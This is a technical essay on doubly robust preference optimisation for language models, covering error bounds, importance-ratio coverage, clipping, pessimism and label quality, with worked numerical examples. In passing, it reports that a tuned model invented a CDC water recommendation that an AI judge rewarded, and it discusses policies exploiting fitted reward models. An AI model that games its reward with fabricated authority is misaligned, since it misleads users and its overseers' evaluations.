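In the last row, $c$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best reward for any prompt. DPO's first term shrinks only if $\beta$ does, while its second term grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The paper recommends $\beta=(C/c)\log n$ for some constant $C$, but this is upside down. The first term equals $n^{-C}$ when

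$$\beta=\frac{c}{C\log n}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $c=1$ and $C=\tfrac12$, the printed formula gives $\beta=4.6$ and a first term of 0.80, while the corrected formula gives $\beta=0.22$ and a first term of 0.01. The corrected formula matches the paper's final rate for DPO, which is $n^{-1/2}\log n$ plus the error in the reference policy.

If $a=0.3$ and $b=0.2$, the error terms are 0.06 for DRPO, 0.2 for PPO and 0.3 for DPO. With the exact reference policy, the DRPO and DPO terms fall to zero and the PPO term stays at 0.2.

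The hidden constants can reverse this order. Xu and colleagues show in the appendix that the bounds depend on the largest importance ratio, $M$. DRPO's product is multiplied by $M$, because an error in a small reference probability becomes a large error in the ratio, while PPO's error is multiplied only by $\sqrt M$. With $M=4$, DRPO's term is 0.24 and PPO's is 0.4. With $M=100$, they are 6 and 2. For a reference error of 0.3, DRPO's term is smaller only if no ratio exceeds about 11. The theorem describes the situation where $M$ stays fixed and the reference error goes to zero, in which DRPO's term eventually becomes smaller than PPO's.

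Converting preferences into rewards adds another constant. Two responses that both nearly always beat the reference policy can have very different rewards. If reward gaps reach 5, the logistic curve is so flat that a small loss in total preference could correspond to a loss in reward about 150 times as large.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly. For DRPO, the policy class must contain the policy that always writes the best response, and every policy in the class must have importance ratios of at most $M$. The reference policy must therefore already write the best response to each prompt with probability at least $1/M$, unless many responses tie for best. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice question but not for a page of text. DPO's bound requires every possible response to have at least a fixed probability, so a minimum of 0.001 would allow no more than 1,000 responses per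 prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem with a similar difference: DPO needs the data to cover all responses to reach the best policy, while reinforcement learning that samples new responses needs only partial coverage.

### Whether the bounds are tight

A smaller upper bound does not prove that a method is better, because the other bounds may be loose. Xu and colleagues argue in the appendix that the bounds for PPO and DPO are tight. They cite earlier lower bounds for the $\sqrt{v/n}$ term and describe two examples for the error terms, but they do not give proofs for the examples or state all the conditions each one needs. They give no matching lower bound for DRPO.

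They say that a fixed error in the reference policy causes a lasting loss for DPO. The A/B example contradicts this when the policy class is unrestricted. People prefer B 70 per cent of the time, so its reward is higher than A's by $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. With unlimited data and $\beta=0.2$, DPO writes B 94.5 per cent of the time with the right reference policy and 88.5 per cent with the wrong one (0.9, 0.1). With $\beta=0.1$, the figures are 99.9 and 99.8 per cent. The loss disappears as $\beta$ shrinks, even though the error in the reference policy stays the same. It lasts only if the policy class is too limited to compensate for that error, which is plausible for a real language model but is a different source of error.

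For PPO, according to the appendix, the loss can be proportional to the error in the reward model, for example when rewards are linear and prompts are Gaussian. In the simplest version of that setting, the loss shrinks faster than the error. Suppose each prompt has two responses, the difference in their rewards is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian features, and the policy picks the response with the higher fitted reward. If the fitted weights are at an angle $\phi$ to the true ones, the lost reward is proportional to $1-\cos\phi$, or roughly $\phi^2/2$. Halving a small error cuts the loss to a quarter, because the policy makes mistakes only on prompts where the two responses have nearly equal rewards. Plain reward-model training could therefore do much better than its bound suggests.

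### What a finite VC index means for a transformer

The VC index $v$ of a neural network is finite but typically at least as large as the number of parameters. Xu and colleagues tuned models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. If $v$ is 1.5 billion, the log must contain 150 billion comparisons for $\sqrt{v/n}$ to fall to 0.1. In any realistic log, $n$ is smaller than $v$, so the term exceeds 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because total preference always lies between 0 and 1.

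The method may still work. Tuning starts from a trained model, runs for a limited number of steps and stays near the anchor, so it reaches only a small part of what the architecture could represent. A useful bound would need to measure the complexity of that part, which the VC index doesn't do. The theorem describes how the errors of the two fitted models combine, but a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons are enough.

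### Win rates on summaries and dialogue

The first test used summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), again with a misspecified reference policy. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, with instructions to prefer the shorter one if it kept the main idea.

| Baseline | Share of comparisons DRPO won |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
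| IPO | 98.5% |

These baselines are all related to DPO. DRPO also clearly beat PPO and ordinary DPO. Every figure in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 comparisons per baseline. In that case, the 95 per cent interval for the result against ORPO is about 51 to 64 per cent.

The second test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. DRPO did best with a general preference model, which does not assume Bradley-Terry. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, DRPO won 57 per cent of comparisons with PPO, which used the same reward model, and roughly tied with DPO.

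On AlpacaEval 2.0, Xu and colleagues describe DRPO as comparable to Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO, which are designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs, and better than the other variants. Calling it comparable to Dr. DPO is generous, because Dr. DPO's length-adjusted win rate was more than five percentage points higher than that of any other method in this test, including DRPO.

As with VRPO, the judge sometimes favored answers that only looked good. When asked how much water to drink for smoother skin, a DRPO model said that the US Centers for Disease Control recommends 8 to 12 cups a day. The agency makes no such recommendation, but GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer because it cited a reputable source.

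These tests don't isolate the effect of double robustness. Unlike DPO and its variants, DRPO samples new responses during training and uses a separate preference model. Unlike PPO, it maximises a probability of winning, which levels off at 1, instead of a reward that can keep rising. That difference alone could make it harder for the policy to exploit the fitted model. Xu and colleagues searched over settings for PPO but ran most of the DPO variants with default settings. The 98.5 per cent win rate over IPO is especially hard to attribute to the correction, because IPO aims at the same total preference. Poorly suited default settings seem a likelier explanation, although IPO is also more sensitive to the reference policy.

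The paper does not compare DRPO with a version that removes only the correction, which would be the decisive comparison. It also does not describe cross-fitting in these experiments. If a preference model has been fitted to the same labels used in the correction, its residuals are too small and the correction is too weak.

### Learning from ratings

An earlier paper on numerical ratings does compare the combined method with its parts. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, study logs in which each reader sees one text and gives a numerical response $S$. Write $P^R$ for the distribution of the logged texts and $\hat\mu$ for a model that predicts the response to a text. Their objective for a policy $\pi$ is

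$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(Y_i)}{P^R(Y_i)}\big\{S_i-\hat\mu(Y_i)\big\}+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi(\tilde Y_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde Y_j)}\,\hat\mu(\tilde Y_j),$$

where the texts $\tilde Y_j$ come from a fixed language model $\pi_0$. Lin and colleagues prove that this estimate is doubly robust. Using a fixed model means that nobody has to generate new text during training, but it brings in a second set of importance ratios.

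Lin and colleagues point out that experimenters who assign texts to readers at random know $P^R$ exactly. This knowledge is less useful when the texts come from a fixed collection, because every text outside it has probability zero and overlap would require the tuned model to produce only texts from the collection. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced the known probabilities with those of a language model trained on the texts, so this part of the estimator was also a fitted model.

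They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on two datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. When the aim was to write less hateful comments, the combined objective significantly beat the outcome model alone, but its lead over weighting alone was not quite statistically significant. When the aim was to write messages that increase support for Hong Kong's democracy protests, weighting alone did best, probably because readers' responses were too noisy for the outcome model to predict well.

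Lin and colleagues also trained the outcome model on the Hong Kong data after reversing the sign of every rating. Learning from the outcome model alone became significantly worse, but the combined method improved, for reasons they could not explain. This is more direct evidence for double robustness than DRPO's win rates, though the judgements were noisy. Two human judges agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

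Some ratings are ordered categories, such as poor, good and excellent, with no fixed distance between them. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study whom to treat when the outcome has this form. They consider a yes-or-no treatment for people, not language models. Their method values treating someone who benefits differently from treating someone who does not, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the data give only a range for the share who benefit. If 60 per cent do well with treatment and 40 per cent without, that share could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent. The method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over that range.

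The limits of the range involve maxima and minima, which have corners where no derivative exists. Zhang and colleagues smooth the corners and then add an orthogonal correction. Like DRPO's, their regret bound contains the product of the two nuisance errors, but it also contains the squared error of the outcome model multiplied by a factor that grows as the smoothing becomes finer. Double robustness therefore holds only in part, because this second term remains even when the treatment model is exact. The policy class may grow with the data, but its VC dimension must stay below $\sqrt n$, or 1,000 for a million records.

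In their simulations, the correction accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and smoothing made little difference. When the nuisance models were very accurate and the sample had 5,000 records, the uncorrected estimator chose better policies, because the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed.

### Pessimism

Other methods leave the error in place but limit the harm it causes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known of these, pessimism, in which the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, with larger penalties where the data are sparse.

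Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.3, with standard errors of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.7. The third response appears in only a few comparisons. A policy that maximises estimated reward picks the third. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.8, 0.7 and −0.1, so a pessimistic policy picks the first. If every estimate is within two standard errors of the truth, the pessimistic choice is worse than the best response by at most four times the standard error of the best. The log therefore has to cover only the best response well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a similar example to show why plain optimisation needs good coverage of every candidate, since a response with few records may be picked just because its estimate happens to be too high.

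Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied this argument to preference data. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With suitable coverage, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. Under the same conditions, they construct cases where the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size.

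A later result weakens that contrast. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that using the estimates directly, without pessimism, is efficient when the objective includes a KL penalty and the data cover the relevant policies. Under these conditions, halving the error takes only about twice as much data, with or without Bradley-Terry. The two results are compatible because the KL penalty stops the policy from putting all its weight on a response that the anchor rarely produces. Avoiding pessimism also saves computation. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) keeps pessimism, combining a pessimistic reward fit with a noise term for each label and a penalty on long answers.

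Pessimism helps when there is too little data, but it does not correct a misspecified model. In the earlier three-response example, more comparisons made DPO more precise but left its ranking wrong, so a penalty based on the standard error would not fix the ranking. A doubly robust correction can address such an error if the reference policy is right. A developer could combine the two methods by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each policy's doubly robust estimate before comparing policies.

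### Planning for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set of possible truths and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have applied it to preference data. The training loss becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\theta],$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of the logged data, $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and the budget $\delta$ sets how large a shift to prepare for. Researchers have built versions of DPO on this formula. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to spans of tokens, and its method improved on the ordinary version in most tests with unfamiliar mathematics and coding problems. The tests covered two models with 8 billion parameters.

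Pessimism and worst-case planning can lead to the same formula. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an adjusted reward from both starting points. If the uncertainty about a reward is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the adjusted reward is

$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=m-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the anchor and makes the penalty in the formula larger. With $\beta=0.5$, the three responses in the example above score 0.99, 0.80 and 0.81, so the first again ranks highest.

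Preparing for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. Wang and colleagues assume that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the fitted rewards sum to at most $\delta$. The policy with the best worst-case reward then maximises its expected fitted reward minus $\delta$ times its largest response probability. Suppose three responses have fitted rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta=2$. That policy chooses each response with probability 1/3, which discards all the information in the fitted rewards.

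Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, comparing the policy with the best policy for each possible set of true rewards. In the example, the resulting policy writes the three responses 53, 43 and 3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted rewards rank the responses correctly, this policy earns at least as much true reward as the one that guards against the worst-case reward.

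They tested both on a language model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. The table shows the highest average improvement each method reached during training, as measured by the stronger model.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO (a variant of PPO that compares responses in groups) | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
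| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both explicitly cautious baselines, the penalty for disagreement and the worst-case reward, did worse than plain PPO. The comparison somewhat favours the regret method, because Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to set its error budget $\delta$ and tune its other settings. A developer who has only a log of human comparisons would have to set $\delta$ some other way, and if it is too small, the true rewards fall outside the set the guarantee covers.

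## Checking whether the logged responses cover the new policy

A log contains evidence about a response only if the reference policy had a real chance of producing it or a similar one. Xu and colleagues therefore assume a limit, $M$, on the importance ratios. For estimates of total preference, their bound on the smallest attainable variance grows in proportion to $M$, their bound on the extra variance from errors in the fitted models to $M^{3/2}$, and their bound on the squared bias to $M^2$. Raising $M$ from 10 to 1,000 multiplies these bounds by 100, 1,000 and 10,000, respectively.

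### How ratios multiply over a text

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this product to reweight DPO. If the new policy makes each of 300 tokens 2 per cent more likely than the reference policy did, the ratio is $1.02^{300}$, or about 380. At 5 per cent per token, it is about 2.3 million. Any finite set of responses with positive probabilities has a largest ratio, so the assumption that the ratios are bounded can hold even when the bound is too large to give a useful guarantee.

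Similarly, the KL divergence for a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). A divergence of 0.01 nats per token (the nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms) becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens.

If the new policy produces responses that the reference policy never produces, no estimator can replace the missing data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem for offline reinforcement learning that divides how often the best policy takes each action in each situation by how often the logging policy does, and uses the largest of these ratios. Enough data will lead to a nearly optimal policy if the largest ratio is finite, but no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the logging policy if it is infinite.

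Pan and colleagues give a related result for DPO, that a training step doesn't change the probability of a response that can't appear in the data. This is too strong for a language model, because probabilities must sum to one and all responses share the same parameters. Nguyen and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, that as the policy moves away from the source, part of DPO's loss can lower the probability of both responses in a logged pair, which moves probability to text that nobody has judged.

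### What a log is worth at a given divergence

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]},$$

where the approximation uses the fact that true ratios average one over the log. The logarithm of a response's ratio is a sum over many tokens, so it may be roughly Gaussian, which makes the ratio log-normal. If the logarithm has variance $v$, its mean over the log must be $-v/2$ for the ratio to average one. Over the new policy's own responses, its mean is $+v/2$, which is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. Hence $v=2\,\mathrm{KL}$, and

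$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{v}=e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The Gaussian approximation is least reliable for very large ratios, which matter most here. But a weaker limit on the effective sample size holds for any distribution of the ratios. The average of $w^2$ over the log equals the average of $w$ over the new policy's responses. This average is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the effective sample size is at most $n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$.

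The next table shows the results of both formulas for 100,000 comparisons. The last column gives the standard error of the doubly robust estimate, assuming that the ratios are log-normal, both fitted models are correct, and judges are evenly split on every pair.

| Divergence (nats) | Effective size, log-normal | Upper limit, any shape | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36,800 | 60,700 | 0.0015 |
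| 1 | 13,500 | 36,800 | 0.0028 |
| 3 | 248 | 4,980 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 5 | 674 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 248 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 12 | 9 |

Published experiments cover this whole range. Kallus allowed a divergence of 0.5 nats in his language-model test. Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats when tuning a model to write positive film reviews. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) compares methods at divergences below 10 nats, because policies above that show clear signs of overfitting. A log from the starting model could therefore be used to evaluate a lightly tuned policy well, but it would be nearly useless for many of these published policies.

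A standard error of 9 looks absurd for a probability, and an analyst would rarely see it because it comes from responses with enormous ratios that a log of this size would almost never contain. Without those responses, the estimate may look stable, but it depends mostly on the preference model.

An average divergence can also hide poor coverage on some prompts. If half the prompts have a divergence of 1 nat and half have 5, the average is 3, but the effective size is 9 instead of 248.

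Logged responses can cover one policy much better than another with the same divergence. In best-of-$N$ selection, a model writes $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound of $\log N-1+1/N$ on the divergence of this policy from the original model. For $N=16$ the bound is 1.84 nats, and the log-normal formula would give an effective size of about 2,500 at that divergence. The actual effective size is larger, about 12,100 with continuous scores, because no ratio can exceed 16.

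### What clipping gives up

Clipping replaces every ratio above a chosen level with that level. This caps the influence of any one record and lowers the variance, but the weighted data then leave out part of the new policy's probability. The next table shows how much of that probability remains when the ratios are log-normal. It uses Xu and colleagues' upper limits of 100 and 40 for evaluation and 2.5 for training.

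| Clipping level | 1 nat | 3 nats | 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 84% | 57% |
| 40 | 99% | 74% | 46% |
| 2.5 | 70% | 33% | 17% |

For the unrepresented share of responses, the doubly robust estimator relies on the preference model alone. If the reference policy is correct, the bias equals that share multiplied by the preference model's average error on those responses. The new policy produces them much more often than the source did, so the log contains few examples of them for training the preference model.

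Suppose the divergence is 3 nats and the log contains 100,000 comparisons. Clipping the weights at 100 reduces the standard error from about 0.02 to about 0.005 but leaves 16 per cent of the new policy unrepresented. If the preference model underestimates the win rate of those responses by 20 percentage points, the estimate is too low by 0.032, and clipping has made it less accurate. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error without clipping would be about 0.07, so the same clipping would help. The best clipping level depends on the size of the log and on the preference model's error in the region where that error is hardest to measure.

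Xu and colleagues call their training limits "fairly casual" and acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially.

Nguyen and colleagues want both responses in each pair to represent the new policy, which makes the problem harder. Their weight is the product of two ratios, so with log-normal ratios the effective size falls to $n\,e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL of 1 nat, 100,000 comparisons have an effective size of about 1,800. In an example with four possible responses, they found that weighting kept DPO's implicit penalty pointing in nearly the same direction as the KL penalty, even when $\beta$ was small, whereas without weights the two could point in opposite directions. In language model experiments, their clipped method also resisted overoptimisation better than unweighted training, especially with weak regularisation. The paper's text describes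 a maximum weight, but its printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would impose a minimum.

### Weighting tokens or features

Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids enormous products. PPO does this when it compares the current policy with the slightly older version that generated the latest batch. This weighting also assumes that both policies would have produced the same surrounding text.

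Suppose a response has two words, and judges approve only if both are good. The logged policy chooses a good word half the time, and the new policy does so 80 per cent of the time, so their true approval rates are 0.25 and 0.64. Weighting the logged approvals by the whole response's ratio gives the correct rate, $1.6^2\times0.25=0.64$. Weighting by one word's ratio gives $1.6\times0.25=0.40$, which is the approval rate if the new policy chooses one word and the old policy chooses the other. Adding the separate gain of 0.15 from each word to the logged rate gives 0.55, which is still too low. This sum is a good approximation for small policy changes and gets worse as changes accumulate.

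Another approach is to require overlap only in features that matter to judges. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by comparing how much a set of known features varies under each policy. Suppose the only relevant feature is whether a response cites a source, which happens in 10 per cent of logged responses and 50 per cent of the target policy's. The variances are 0.09 and 0.25, so the coverage coefficient is 2.8, even if the two policies' probabilities for an exact wording differ by a factor of millions. The coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the logging policy's.

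An analyst could use the same idea for evaluation by weighting each response by the ratio of its features' probabilities. If a policy has moved 6 nats in total but only 1 nat in the features that affect preferences, the log-normal effective size rises from less than 1 to 13,500. This works only if the features include everything that both matters to the judges and has changed under the policy. If tuning also made the model more likely to invent facts, and the features record only length and tone, the weights would not reflect that change. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption by requiring rewards to be linear in the known features.

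Bhargava and colleagues reduce the space of responses differently, by keeping only the most frequent responses to each prompt and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This makes the calculation manageable but assumes that the policies never produce any other response.

### When the recorded model is not the reference policy

Ye and colleagues say the reference policy is typically known or can be specified well. This is reasonable when a developer samples responses from the model it is about to tune. For public data, they rely on a good substitute. They treat the reference policy for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset as correct because they fitted a model to the same data. Xu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the Ye paper, cite the work behind that dataset as an example of responses from a model other than the one being tuned.

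A model fitted to the responses may not give probabilities accurate enough for weighting. Ye and colleagues think the reference policy for Reddit summaries is wrong, partly because DPO improved little on the imitation model there. But a small improvement has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence about whether the ratios are accurate.

If a log mixes several models, and the analyst has them all and knows how often each supplied responses, the reference probability is their weighted average,

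$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_k s_k\,\pi_k(y\mid x),$$

where $s_k$ is the share of responses from model $k$. A mixture can provide better overlap than any of its parts. If the new policy itself wrote a tenth of the responses, no ratio can exceed 10, whatever the length of the text.

If the source models are unavailable, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish logged responses from new ones. With equal numbers of each, the true odds that a response is new equal its importance ratio, and the classifier estimates those odds. When the classifier is almost certain about every response, its estimates can't reliably separate a ratio of 1,000 from a ratio of a million, so this method also works best when the policies are close.

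Even with the right model on file, its default probabilities may be wrong because of how the developer sampled or selected responses:

| Practice | Actual probability in the log | Error from using default probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | Raises each token's probability to a power above 1, then rescales | Ratios too small for unusual wording |
| Truncated sampling | Zero for any response containing an excluded token | Missing responses appear to have finite ratios |
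| Filtering | Zero if removed, higher than the default if kept | Ratios too large for kept responses |
| Best-of-$N$ selection | Higher for high-scoring responses, lower for the rest | Ratios too small for low-scoring responses |
| Choosing pairs that differ | Depends on both responses | No ratio for a single response is enough |

These errors can be large. At a temperature of 0.7, tokens with default probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have actual probabilities of 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Best-of-16 selection makes a median-scoring response about 2,000 times less likely. Truncation can remove overlap altogether. If the new policy samples an excluded token 1 per cent of the time at each of 300 steps, 95 per cent of its responses could never have entered the log.

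### Pairs that are not independent draws

The formula for total preference also requires two independent draws from the same policy. The draws are no longer independent if a developer keeps only pairs in which the responses differ. In the earlier A/B example, the reference policy writes A 80 per cent of the time, the new policy writes each response half the time, and judges prefer B to A 70 per cent of the time, so the true total preference is 0.56. If the log keeps only pairs with one A and one B, and the developer still uses the original reference probabilities, both estimates are too high. The weighted estimate is 0.97, and the doubly robust estimate with a preference model fixed at 0.5 is 0.69.

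Even with the right preference model, the doubly robust estimate is 0.50, which is wrong because the direct part uses the logged responses as opponents, and half of them are now B. Double robustness doesn't protect against a selection rule that changes the opponents. Fitting the reference policy to the filtered responses doesn't help either, because the fitted policy gives each response a probability of one half and every ratio becomes one.

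If the analyst knows the rule, the solution is to draw new opponents from the reference policy and weight each record by the probability of the whole pair,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}{q(y,y'\mid x)},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the pair entered the log. Pairs of identical responses have zero probability under this rule, but their contribution is known because judges choose between them at random.

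A log of mixed models can have the opposite problem. Suppose one model always writes A, another always writes B, and each pair comes from a single model chosen at random. The log then contains no comparisons of A with B, even though each response makes up half of it and overlap looks perfect for a new policy that always writes B. The weighted estimate is 0.50, while the true preference for B over a random response from the mixture is 0.60. A correct preference model would fix the estimate, but the log contains no data showing that people prefer B.

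### Diagnosing poor overlap

An analyst can start with the effective sample size, calculated before clipping. A low value is a clear sign of poor coverage, but a high one may mislead because the largest ratios may belong to responses missing from the log. If the ratios are log-normal and the KL divergence between the policies is 5 nats, a typical sample of 100,000 responses gives an effective size of roughly 100, although the true value is about 5.

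The next check is to compute the largest weights' share of the total and read the responses that carry them. If ten responses account for a quarter of the weight, the estimate depends heavily on very few judgements. Reading them may reveal a formatting error or a response from another model. This check does not detect weights that are too small, as in the A/B example when the analyst overestimates B's probability.

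The average weight should be close to one. An average well above one suggests that the fitted reference policy underestimates the probability of some responses, and an average well below one suggests missing coverage or ratios that are too small. But errors can cancel, and the average is noisy when overlap is poor. At 5 nats, a typical sample of 100,000 log-normal ratios averages about 0.9, which looks acceptable even though overlap is poor.

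Comparing other averages makes this check stronger. For example, the weighted average length of the logged responses should match the average length of the new policy's responses. In the A/B example with B's probability fitted at 0.4, the average weight is 0.92, which is close to 1, but the weighted share of B is only 0.25 when the new policy writes B half the time. These comparisons need no human labels, and an analyst can repeat them for each kind of prompt.

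Finally, the analyst can recompute the estimate at several clipping levels, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300. If the estimate changes substantially, it depends on a few heavily weighted records or on the preference model that replaces them. If it stays the same, the preference model may be accurate for those responses, or the log may contain no responses with high ratios. Under truncated sampling, the estimate could stay the same even if most of the new policy's responses had no chance of appearing in the log.

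All of these checks start from logged responses, so they can miss responses that the new policy would produce but the log lacks. Sampling from the new policy and calculating each response's log-ratio can help find these gaps. The average log-ratio estimates the KL divergence, and the individual values show which prompts have poor coverage. If the divergence is 5 nats and the ratios are log-normal, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.1 nats, which is precise enough to show that the log is unsuitable. The calculation still requires correct reference probabilities that account for any truncation or filtering.

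### Collecting fresh comparisons

When overlap is poor, asking people to compare new responses with reference responses often takes fewer comparisons than it seems. In the log-normal example with evenly split judges, about 500 fresh comparisons give the same precision as a log of 100,000 at 3 nats, and nine are enough at 5 nats. At 1 nat, it would take about 31,000, so the old log is still valuable.

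For policy learning, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed by any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy. In the worst case, this number must grow like $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy's parameters, where $C$ is their coverage coefficient. Poorer coverage makes $C$ larger, so the same error requires more comparisons.

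They then study a version of DPO that collects a new batch from the current policy after each update. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target and writes more informative responses, so the next batch has better coverage. The total cost becomes roughly the larger of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon},$$

where $R$ limits the distance from the starting policy to the target. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, this is about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million. The first batch must still contain about $C$ comparisons, because the starting policy has to produce enough useful responses for learning to begin.

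Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a set of responses chosen in advance to vary the features as informatively as possible. This removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds, but finding the set requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

The theory assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, rewards that are linear in the features, and a policy class that contains the target. Its constants are also too large for planning batch sizes. With ten features and $\beta R=1$, the printed constant alone would require each batch to exceed 280,000 times $C$. The stronger practical evidence comes from the alignment experiments, where repeatedly sampling from the current policy outperformed offline training and gave steady gains over successive rounds.

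A person or an AI judge must compare the new responses in those rounds. Kim and colleagues warn that training repeatedly on the same AI judge can lead to overfitting, and Pan and colleagues cite evidence that relying too heavily on a model's own responses can make training unstable. A developer who combines new comparisons with an older log must also check that similar judges labelled similar prompts in both.

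## Checking who labelled the pairs and which pairs were labelled

So far $g^*(x,y,y')$ has stood for the probability that an unspecified judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. In a real log, particular people judged particular pairs, and the correction in a doubly robust estimator pulls the estimate towards their average choices. If that average is not what we want to learn, the estimate will be wrong even with a perfect preference model and an exact reference policy.

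An estimate of total preference depends on four conditions about how the labels arose. Each label must reflect the judge's view of the texts shown. Which judge sees which prompt must not depend on unrecorded traits. Labels may be missing only for recorded reasons. The records must also be independent, or the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

### The label a judge would have given

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, put the first two conditions in causal terms. They treat the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Every judge has a potential label $Z(x,y,y')$ for every prompt and pair, including all the ones that judge never sees. A developer wants the average potential label over all judges, but the log contains only the average label among judges who saw the pair. The two are equal,

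$$\mathbb{E}[Z(x,y,y')]=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\mid X=x,\,Y^{(1)}=y,\,Y^{(2)}=y'\big],$$

under three assumptions. The recorded label must be the judge's potential label for the texts shown (they call this consistency, which is unrelated to the consistency of an estimator). The other two carry over from the drug study: which prompt and pair a judge receives must be unrelated to that judge's potential labels, and overlap must hold.

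The first assumption fails when a judge clicks without reading. Suppose a fifth of judges always pick the response on the left, and careful judges prefer the new policy's response 70 per cent of the time. If the new policy's response is always on the left, it wins 76 per cent of comparisons. If the developer randomises the order, it wins 66 per cent, because the careless labels are still in the data and now pull the estimate towards one half. Randomising also lets the developer detect the careless labels, because the left-hand response wins 60 per cent of the time. If careful judges have no bias towards either side, the developer can use the excess over 50 per cent to recover the 70 per cent.

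A reward model's accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of error. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For a small model, flipping 16 per cent halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses; for a larger model, it took 33 per cent. Flipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than flipping the 30 per cent with the largest. Careless labels are presumably hardest to spot in close pairs.

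### Experts who write expert prompts

The second assumption fails when people judge answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and like the jargon. Expertise influences both the prompt and the label, so it is a confounder.

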